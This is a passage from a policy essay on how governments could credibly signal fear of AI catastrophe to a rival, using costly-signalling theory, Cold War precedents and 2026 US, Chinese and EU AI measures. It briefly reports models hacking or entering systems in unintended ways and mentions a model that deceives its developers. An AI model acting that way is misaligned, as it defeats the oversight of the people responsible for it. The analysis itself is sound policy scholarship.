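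The calm tone of Soviet diplomacy was also weaker evidence than the May estimate assumed, because Malenkov's fall had shown Soviet officials what could happen to someone who sounded frightened. The same lesson partly answers McFarlane's question about diplomatic channels. Andropov did tell Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, in June 1983 that war might come through miscalculation, which was as close as a Soviet leader was likely to get to admitting fear.

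The orders to KGB officers were the best evidence available, because Moscow had no wish to deceive the officers who read them. Some American officials suspected that the Soviets had meant the orders to leak, but in July 1985 American analysts wrote that they strongly doubted this. They also thought Moscow was unlikely to have leaked secret messages by word of mouth, because it could not have controlled the timing or content of what got out. The orders showed that the KGB's leaders wanted warning of an attack, but a cautious government would want that whether or not it expected one.

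## What makes a signal too costly to fake

If Soviet leaders did fear an American attack in 1983, their speeches could not prove it, because Moscow had been accusing Washington of planning war for decades. A government that fears AI has a similar problem and needs a costly signal to convince its rival.

### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to send a credible signal. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for example on mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. For the second method, Fearon mainly had in mind audience costs, the punishment that voters inflict on a leader who abandons a public commitment. In Fearon's models, leaders who send either signal never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater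 risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Other combinations are possible, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs.

| Signal | When the sender pays | When it separates fearful from unafraid governments | AI example |
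|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | The cost is more than being believed is worth to an unafraid government, but less than it is worth to a fearful one | Building a national AI safety institute |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | As for a sunk cost, provided the sender can't stop paying | Funding an international inspection body every year |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | The penalty cancels what an unafraid government would gain by promising and then cheating | Staking a president's reputation on a public promise |
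| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its word | The forfeit cancels that same gain | Leaving AI chips in a neutral country that may seize them |

Most real signals combine several of these kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, because a government that goes to war recovers some of the expense through lower losses. A government promising restraint instead needs costs that it can recover by keeping the peace.

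### How high the cost must be

Suppose a government can get its rival to slow AI development only by burning money. In the payoff table, a fearful state would then slow down too and gain 180 (from −150 to 30) before subtracting the money burned, while an unafraid state would keep racing and gain 41 (from 40 to 81). If the cost is between 41 and 180, only the fearful state is willing to bear it. At a cost of 100, for example, the fearful state ends up with −70, which is still better than the −150 it gets from an unrestrained race. The unafraid state would end up with −19, which is worse than the 40 it gets if it keeps its money.

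The signal no longer separates the two states if the unafraid one values leadership highly enough. If it values leadership at 600 instead of 100, its payoff rises by 241, from 290 to 531, when its rival slows. It would then accept a loss of 200 to be believed, and the fearful state would not. With these payoffs, an unafraid state would accept a larger loss than the fearful one once it values leadership at more than about 450.

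A state can also be both fearful and ambitious. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and values leadership at 600, it gains 260 by persuading its rival to slow down and then continuing to race. If the rival demanded a payment of 200 as proof of fear, only the two ambitious governments would make it, and both would cheat.

Money spent on institutes or summits can't rule out an ambition to dominate AI. It shows that a government wants to be believed, but a government with that ambition may want to be believed most of all.

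Tying hands works better with the payoffs in the table. Suppose each government can promise to slow down if its rival does, and loses 250 if it breaks the promise.

| Government | No promise | Promises and slows | Promises and races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful, V = 100 | −150 | 30 | −340 |
| Fearful, V = 600 | 100 | 180 | 110 |
| Unafraid, V = 100 | 40 | 30 | −169 |
| Unafraid, V = 600 | 290 | 180 | 281 |

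Both fearful governments do best by making a promise and keeping it, while both unafraid ones do best by making no promise. A government that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty, so it can accept a very large one, but the less ambitious fearful government would never burn more than 180.

The promise must lapse if the rival races. Otherwise a fearful government could have to either slow alone, for a payoff of −170, or incur the penalty for defending itself. The penalty must also be larger when leadership is worth more. An unafraid government that values leadership at 1000 gains 401 by deceiving its rival, so a penalty of 250 would not stop it. Someone must also notice the broken promise and be able to punish it.

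Installments fail as a signal if the sender can stop paying. Suppose a government promises five payments of 20, and its rival slows down after the first. The unafraid state with V at 100 can pay once, stop, and end up with 61, more than the 40 it would get from an open race. Installments are more useful if the rival can resume racing as soon as a payment is late.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

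Patell and Guest adapt these models to ask how the United States could credibly promise adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. In their model, an adversary that doesn't believe the promise can start a war before the United States gains the advantage.

They conclude that sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained America from an aggressive one. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and an aggressive America would gain 300 by exploiting its advantage. Being believed is then worth 100 to a restrained America, which avoids the war, and 400 to an aggressive America, which also exploits its advantage. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive America from sending the signal would already have deterred a restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

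A penalty of at least 300 for breaking the promise can still protect the adversary, because even an aggressive America then has nothing to gain by exploiting its lead. Both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so the adversary is safe but does not learn which kind it faces. The adversary would learn this only if the penalty were larger and an aggressive America preferred fighting now to holding an advantage it could not use.

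Patell and Guest name two problems that make any such promise hard to believe. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Foreign governments might also have lost the means to punish it by then. The type shift problem is that a restrained government may later turn aggressive. If an adversary would lose 100 from war and 500 from being exploited, it will refrain from war only if it thinks the chance of such a change is 20% or less.

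Patell and Guest's most concrete answer is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if America keeps its word. America could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America broke its promise. Patell and Guest admit that it is hard to decide how much escrow would be enough, and that a sufficiently powerful America might take the chips back by force. They also think America is very unlikely to agree to such a plan today.

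Fear of AI is in one respect easier to demonstrate than restraint, because a fearful state may be willing to give up more to be believed. It expects a catastrophe that a joint slowdown would let it escape, while an unafraid state does not. This advantage disappears among very ambitious governments, and sunk costs then fail as signals much as they do in Patell and Guest's model.

The power shift problem applies to fear almost unchanged, because a government about to build superintelligence may not care what voters or allies will think afterwards. The type shift problem applies less well, because although new officials can discard their predecessors' fear, as Trump's officials did in 2025, they inherit the same technology, and an accident could frighten them too. Proving fear also doesn't commit a government to restraint, since one that dreads losing control of AI might still use a controllable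 system against its rivals.

### Why honest governments pay too

Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than making threats, partly because a leader may lose nothing by making an honest threat. A leader who sincerely threatens war in public won't back down, and so won't incur the audience cost of doing so. Money spent on weapons isn't wasted either, because the weapons will help if war comes.

Reassuring signals usually leave an honest government worse off. Yoder reviews the signals that scholars most often recommend, including cutting forces, forgoing easy expansion and choosing defensive weapons when offensive ones are more efficient. Each makes it harder for a government to attack its rival but can also weaken it against that rival or a third country. A government that limits its own AI development takes a similar risk.

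Arms control agreements present the same difficulty. One that benefits both sides equally is weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a hostile government would sign it too. A convincing agreement has to favor the state receiving the signal, which even a peaceful sender will hesitate to accept.

Audience costs may not help much either. Yoder argues that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to an adversary, and cites experiments that found audience costs for assurances to be absent or weaker than those for threats. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment with more hopeful results, but they too doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival when doing so seemed to benefit the country. Allies might object more strongly, but their objections matter only if they could credibly threaten to leave the alliance. The penalty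 of 250 in the table would probably have to come from something like escrow.

### What experiments and archives show

In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war over territory. Each person read about one kind of signal, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They answered on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

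| Signal | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal was more believable than a free one only when the cost was reducible. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs also made signals more believable, but the difference between high installment costs and no cost could have been due to chance. If governments react the same way, a small safety institute may persuade a rival no more than a speech would.

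Those participants only had to give an opinion. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a bargaining game with real incentives. Those with more reason to stand firm were more likely to burn money, as theory predicts, but opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not the other player had burned money.

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, as well as the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how determined respondents thought a country was. The politicians varied a good deal in how far they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. A government trying to prove its fear of AI may therefore persuade some ministers in a rival cabinet but not others.

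*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) statistically analyzes more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, comparing Soviet behavior with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions influenced the White House more than statements of either kind. Private statements influenced it more than public ones, even though leaders stake less on what they say in private. Katagiri and Min suggest this is because officials receive far too much information, and private messages are easier to notice.

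Other researchers doubt that audience costs matter much outside the laboratory. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders preferred to keep their threats vague, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech. Authoritarian governments also did not see democratic leaders' threats as the theory assumes. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises likewise found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role.

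Almost all of this research is about threats, and Yoder gives good reasons to think reassurance is harder. A government would therefore probably find it harder than this research suggests to prove that it is afraid and wants a joint slowdown. Three Cold War attempts at reassurance are a closer comparison.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise required little immediate sacrifice, because both superpowers had finished their latest atmospheric tests in late 1962. It constrained Kennedy only loosely, since he could resume testing if Moscow did. A president with little fear of nuclear war could have made the same offer.

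Khrushchev nevertheless responded within weeks. Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full, and on 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. He had rejected a similar American and British proposal the previous August. Negotiators completed the treaty on 25 July. Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the lead American negotiator, that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

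In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave Kennedy's gestures much of the credit for the thaw. But Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments, and his quarrel with Mao made better relations with Washington more attractive. Kennedy also had private evidence that Khrushchev was receptive, because the magazine editor Norman Cousins had visited Khrushchev in April and then urged Kennedy to make a fresh approach. Kennedy's halt applied only to atmospheric tests, and both countries went on testing underground. It seems to have worked as an invitation to someone who already wanted an agreement, and such an invitation does not need to be very costly.

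### Gorbachev's moratorium

Gorbachev gave up more for a smaller return. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times while the Americans carried out more than 20 tests, then resumed testing in February 1987. The sacrifice grew with each month of the halt because Soviet weapons designers fell further behind.

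The Reagan administration was never persuaded. Its officials said Moscow had just completed a busy round of tests and could pause with little disadvantage. They also wanted to continue American tests, partly for the SDI missile shield, so they would probably have refused to join even if they had been certain Gorbachev was sincere.

The moratorium had more effect on Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop most American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also refrained. It dropped the demand before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October. The vote doesn't prove that its supporters trusted Gorbachev, since many had wanted a test ban before he came to power.

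### The troop cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with river-crossing units that an invasion of Western Europe would have needed. The cuts would also make it harder to hold Eastern Europe by force. A Soviet leader who planned to attack or intimidate the West would have had strong reasons not to make these cuts.

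Few American analysts had expected the cuts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, told senators that people would have thought his analysts crazy if they had predicted them a week earlier. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) counts the cuts among the costly signals that convinced the West that Soviet aims had changed.

They did not convince everyone in Washington at once. Reagan needed little persuading. He had already said in Moscow in May 1988 that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded him in January 1989, ordered a long review of policy toward Moscow. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that month that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance.

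Scowcroft's caution had some basis. The Soviet economy was in trouble, so Gorbachev might have cut the army to save money and rebuild it later. Yoder identifies such ambiguity as a general obstacle to reassurance, because a receiver often can't tell which of a sender's aims explains a cooperative act. The cuts would also leave the Soviet Union with more tanks in Europe than NATO had.

Bush's doubts faded during 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. By the time he met Gorbachev in Malta that December, a year after the speech at the United Nations, Bush was ready to offer economic help and faster arms talks.

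## Limits on a country's own AI industry as proof of fear

Gorbachev's troop cuts were convincing partly because he gave up tanks and river-crossing units that a Soviet attack would have needed. A government that fears AI can make its fear convincing in a similar way by slowing its own laboratories. It then gives up progress toward the most powerful AI, and that progress is worth least to a government that expects it to end in disaster.

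### The price of slowing down alone

In the payoff table, a state that slows while its rival races gives up 0.4V but also lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, which is worth 100p. Its net loss is therefore 0.4V − 100p.

| Government | Both race | Only the sender slows | Cost of slowing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful, V = 100 | −150 | −170 | 20 |
| Unafraid, V = 100 | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Fearful, V = 600 | 100 | −120 | 220 |
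| Unafraid, V = 600 | 290 | 51 | 239 |

Burning money fails as a signal of fear when an unafraid government wants to lead so badly that it would pay more than a frightened one. But that government has no reason to fake fear by binding itself, because it would give up the lead it wants. With V at 600, it loses 239 if its rival ignores the gesture. If the rival copies it, the government gets 180 instead of the 290 it expected from a race.

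In the table, ambition also affects the loss from slowing alone much more than fear does. A fearful government with V at 600 loses 220, almost as much as an unafraid one. A government that slows down is probably afraid, but one that refuses may be just as afraid and also desperate to lead.

### When a frightened government should go first

Let q be the chance that the rival follows. If the fearful government with V at 100 slows first, it expects 30q − 170(1 − q). When q is above 10%, this is better than the −150 it gets from a joint race. The fearful government with V at 600 should go first only if it estimates q to be above 73%. The unafraid governments should never go first, because even if the rival is certain to follow, they get 30 instead of 40 with V at 100, and 180 instead of 290 with V at 600.

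A rival with V at 100 would follow if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 7%, because it would then rather slow down than race on alone. The frightened government is therefore justified in going first if it sees at least a one-in-ten chance that its rival is that worried. Going first may also raise that chance, because the rival may take it as evidence that AI is dangerous.

These results hold only if the sender cannot restart once its rival has slowed. Otherwise an unafraid government could pause, wait for its rival to follow, and then race ahead.

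### Five tests for a self-imposed limit

A limit on AI is evidence of fear to the extent that an unafraid government would not have adopted it. Five tests help to judge this.

A limit is stronger evidence of fear if it slows frontier development. Labeling rules and customer protections may be valuable, but a laboratory can obey them all and keep racing to build more advanced models. Even a ban on releasing a model may slow its developer very little, because it can still use the model internally to help build the next one.

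A limit on AI is stronger evidence that a government fears catastrophe if it also covers the state's own projects, including military ones. A government that limits companies but exempts its army may fear criminals or foreign customers, or may want the best AI for itself. If it fears that AI could escape human control, it has little reason to think that a system is safer in military hands.

**Outsiders can see it.** A secret limit may be perfectly sincere, but it can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it.

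**The limit is hard to reverse.** Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the race, and an unafraid government with V at 100 slows for the first tenth. It loses 3.9 points by slowing. If it then speeds up while its rival slows for the rest of the race, it gains 36.9 points, so the bluff is worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is above about 11%. If the limit lasts for half the race, the government loses 19.5 points for a possible gain of 20.5, and would have to be 95% sure that the rival would follow.

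Patell and Guest discuss a stronger option that they call a foreclosure guarantee, an act that makes it very difficult or impossible to break one's word later. Dismantling a data center comes closer to this than signing a decree. They also point out that to reassure an adversary, restraint only has to last until the strategic situation changes.

A limit on a country's own AI industry is better evidence of fear when fear of AI explains it better than other motives do. The details of the limit often help show whether this is so. For example, a censor cares about what the public reads, so a rule covering models that the public will never use is hard to explain as censorship.

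A limit can pass these tests to different degrees. The first test matters most, because if a limit doesn't slow frontier development, a government that doesn't fear catastrophe still gets the progress it wants, however visible or permanent the limit is.

### American limits

The harshest American measure was the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

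The order hurt a leading American company, and Beijing could see the harm. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) described both the order and the shutdown. But a model that might escape human control is dangerous whoever uses it, so a rule based on nationality suggests fear of foreign misuse or spying rather than fear of losing control of it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a further motive. A senior official said Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about the model's vulnerabilities and damaged the government's trust.

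The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models, though locking out foreign employees may have slowed its research a little. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, on 30 June, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. That problem would affect almost any limit that one country adopts alone.

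Washington could use the same power again. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He added that "you can't give models the control over humans", which is closer to a fear of losing control than the reasons officials gave in June. The threat of another order may restrain companies more than the 18-day ban did, but foreigners can't easily measure the threat's effect.

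Ten days before the June order, Trump had set up a gentler system of government access to new models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. This earlier order expressly rules out using the system to create mandatory licensing. Officials decide which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, so a model that was good at deceiving its own developers but poor at hacking might not qualify.

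The history of the order suggests that the president did not want it to slow anyone down. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about competitiveness, then cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying at the time that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

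Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "steerable, and controllable". A government can want both wide use and control, but an American limit that bound military projects would conflict with this policy.

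Foreign officials also can't tell how strict pre-release access is in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing in mid-October, when the government had still not published its framework. If US officials are privately making companies delay dangerous models, the United States is accepting some of the disadvantages of restricting its own industry and getting almost none of the credit.

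The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is more public. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

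In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will report to the companies' boards, so Beijing may learn that an audit took place without learning what the auditors found.

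Part of the accord does reflect worry about AI itself. It asks companies to make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, after several models had done so. A government concerned only with China would not have needed this clause, but one that wanted to calm American voters might have. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which a government unafraid of AI could easily accept.

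### Chinese limits

China has stricter rules for AI companies than the United States, but they mostly restrict what the public sees. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the country's registration system for chatbots to a 2022 regulation on the algorithms that recommend news and videos, which required companies to register their algorithms and promote "positive energy". The 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a very powerful model without registering it if it keeps the model to itself.

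Fear of AI also poorly explains the timing of Chinese regulation. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown how far China trailed, regulators proposed requiring companies to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was softer. A government that feared AI would have had reason to tighten its rules as models improved, whichever country was ahead. However, this history ends in mid-2025, before the most alarming accidents.

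The Chinese government can severely restrict and penalize its own companies. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. If it has placed no comparable limits on frontier AI laboratories, it has probably chosen not to. It may not be very afraid of AI, or it may think AI is too important to slow down.

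The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, uses stronger language than earlier versions. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that its drafters see a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and call for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. They also issued it in English, which Thorbecke takes as a sign that they wanted Western readers. The framework is a policy document that can prepare officials for later limits, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from training anything. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay published before version 3.0, judged that Chinese rhetoric about AI risk was still more widespread than concrete policy.

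Chinese legislation would be much better evidence of fear than registration if it covered unreleased models and state laboratories, but a promise to legislate is easy to make. MIRI records that Xi called in July for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Those standards could cover training.

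The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 would restrict 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the draft does not limit what Chinese laboratories develop. It also exempts technology that is already public and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. These rules would appeal just as much to a government that wanted to protect its industry's secrets or gain a bargaining chip against Washington.

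China's continued tolerance of open releases is evidence that its government does not fear an AI catastrophe. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and alter the models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they have published its weights. China's 2025 safety framework warned that open models make misuse easier to spread. A government that took this warning seriously would have a strong reason to stop companies from publishing their most capable models.

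A Chinese government that feared AI catastrophe might still hesitate to stop companies from publishing their models, because open models win those companies foreign users and officials may think that today's models are not yet dangerous enough to withhold. But a published model cannot be recalled, so a government that waits until a model is clearly dangerous may act too late.

### The European Union's postponement

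Legislators can postpone even binding limits before they apply. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days before that date postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

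These duties were never a good signal of fear of catastrophe, because they mostly protect people's safety and rights in everyday uses of AI, and the Act exempts military systems. European lawmakers delayed them even though the Act had taken years to negotiate and companies had begun preparing for it, so a rival should be even more cautious about a limit that one leader can cancel with a signature. The Europeans at least had to change their law in public, so everyone knew about the change.

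The table applies the five tests to each measure as it stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Slows frontier work | Binds state projects | Visible abroad | Hard to reverse | Best explained by fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Anthropic's models | Lifted after 18 days | Slightly | No | Yes | No | Partly; mainly misuse |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary; framework unpublished in October | Hardly | No | Barely | No | Partly; mainly hacking |
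| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines 31 December | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Chinese registration | In force | No | No | Yes | Somewhat | No; mainly content control |
| Chinese framework 3.0 | Published September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Chinese legislation | Promised | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet | Potentially | Unknown |
| Chinese export controls | Draft | No | No | Yes | No | Weakly |
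| Chinese open releases | Continuing | No limit | No limit | Yes | Published weights are permanent | Evidence against fear |
| EU high-risk duties | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Hardly | Not the military | Yes | No | No; mainly safety and rights in everyday uses |

A Chinese or American official who looked only at these measures could reasonably conclude that the other government worries about AI, especially about hacking and misuse. None of the measures would show that the other government was willing to fall behind to avoid losing control of AI.

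### Stronger limits

A government could cap the computing power that anyone, including its military, may use to train a model. This would slow frontier development directly. Large data centers are also hard to hide, though outsiders can't easily tell what runs inside them. The main weakness is that researchers keep finding more efficient methods. If they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could train a model that would originally have needed eight times the cap, while staying within it. The government would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would be another sign that it was serious.

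The level of the cap also matters, because a country whose companies are short of chips could announce a limit that none of them could reach. A rival should therefore ask which planned training runs the cap would prevent.

A government could require developers to get a license before training a frontier model or using one internally, and give officials the power to refuse. Creating the licensing office would be weak evidence of fear, because the office might approve every application. Refusing a license to the country's leading company would be much stronger evidence, especially if the office published its reasons and military laboratories needed licenses too.

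American law might complicate limits on the country's own AI industry. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the constitutional protection of free speech covers model weights, and that any licensing system should include safeguards for speech either way. A license to train a model may raise different legal questions from a license to publish one.

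China has restricted dangerous research before. In 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in China, revealed that he had secretly altered the DNA of twin babies. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Beijing first hailed the work, then punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that people pass on to their children, and required central approval for all research on editing human genes. An embarrassing AI accident could have a similar effect. But gene editing offered no prospect of making China the world's most powerful country, so the government gave up less by restricting it than it would by restricting AI.

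A frightened government can reduce its risk by pausing for a fixed period and resuming unless its rival joins the pause. If the fearful state with V at 100 halts frontier training for the first tenth of the race, it loses 2 points, and gains 162 if its rival then joins it for the rest. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of the rival joining is above about 1%. The fearful state with V at 600 loses 22 points and could gain 72, so a pause is worth trying if it puts that chance above 31%, compared with 73% for a permanent halt.

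The pause must also protect the rival against a restart. If an unafraid state with V at 100 could restart while its rival stayed slow, it would need only an 11% chance of being followed to make the trick worthwhile. If the rival instead noticed the restart within another tenth of the race and started again too, the unafraid state would lose 3.9 points for a possible gain of 4.1, and would have to be 95% sure of being followed.

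The timing of a pause also affects how convincing it is, as it did for Gorbachev's test moratorium, which followed a busy round of Soviet tests. An AI company that has just finished a large training run may likewise need months to study the result, so it gives up little by pausing then. Stopping a run that was about to begin would be more convincing. Extending the pause while the rival kept training would also be stronger evidence of fear than announcing it, because the sender would be falling further behind.

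### Objections to self-binding

A country that is behind often gives up little by pausing. Suppose such a country is unafraid, has V at 100, and expects only 0.2V from a race instead of 0.5V, while its other payoffs stay the same because a joint slowdown would give it time to catch up. It gets 10 from a race, 1 from slowing alone and 30 from a joint slowdown. Even without fear, it should pause first if it sees more than a 31% chance that the leader will follow.

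A Chinese pause would therefore be weaker evidence of fear than an American pause of the same length. Some Chinese executives also think their country is too far behind to face the worst dangers. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks that Americans talk about.

China could instead give up something it has now. If it stopped companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, the companies would probably lose some foreign users, and foreigners would notice immediately. The government could also have commercial reasons to keep models private, so the signal would be more convincing if the government restricted private development too. Alternatively, China could promise to keep its limits after catching up, with a penalty that would bind it to the promise.

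**Secret programs may continue.** A government could stop its public laboratories and move the work to a military one. If a hidden project preserved nine-tenths of the progress, an unafraid government with V at 600 would lose about 24 by pretending to slow down, instead of 239. The less ambitious fearful state would lose close to that, 20, by really slowing down. A pause is therefore convincing only to the extent that the rival could detect such a project. A government can make detection easier by limiting chips and electricity as well as research, since a hidden laboratory needs both.

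**Regulation may serve censorship or industrial policy.** A rival can often tell the motives apart by looking at who escapes the rule. An industrial planner would want to exempt the country's leading companies, or write rules that only they could afford to follow. A censor would have little reason to restrict a model that only helps engineers inside one laboratory. Neither motive would easily explain a rule that stopped a national champion from training such a model. If a rule serves several purposes, a rival should treat it as some evidence of fear, but weaker evidence than the official justification suggests.

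An autocracy can relax a limit on its AI industry more quietly than a democracy can, because its leaders face fewer hostile journalists, courts and opposition parties, as China's do compared with American presidents. Democratic governments also drop limits, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order, but foreigners usually find out. Beijing could partly make up for this by publishing detailed rules that bind many companies, because thousands of employees would then know if the rules changed. Physical limits, such as leaving a data center unbuilt, would help more.

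**The rival may take the lead.** A frightened government that slows down alone gets its worst outcome in the payoff table and still bears nine-tenths of the original risk of catastrophe. With V at 100, this outcome is only 20 points worse than a joint race, so slowing down first can be a sensible gamble. With V at 1000, it is 380 points worse, and few governments that value leadership so highly would slow down first, however frightened they were.

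Such a government could still begin with a smaller step. If it is well ahead, it could halt its most dangerous training runs for less time than its rival would need to catch up, and say publicly what the rival must do for the halt to continue. A government without a lead would have to offer a shorter halt or persuade its rival to stop on the same day.

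## Sharing evidence of danger with a rival

A government that slows its AI industry first gets its worst outcome if its rival keeps racing. It could instead use verifiable disclosure, showing the rival the evidence that frightened it in a form the rival can check, for example by repeating a test. The rival then doesn't have to trust the government or wait for it to make a sacrifice.

### What silence means when proof is possible

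In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may reveal it even if no law requires them to, because buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide.

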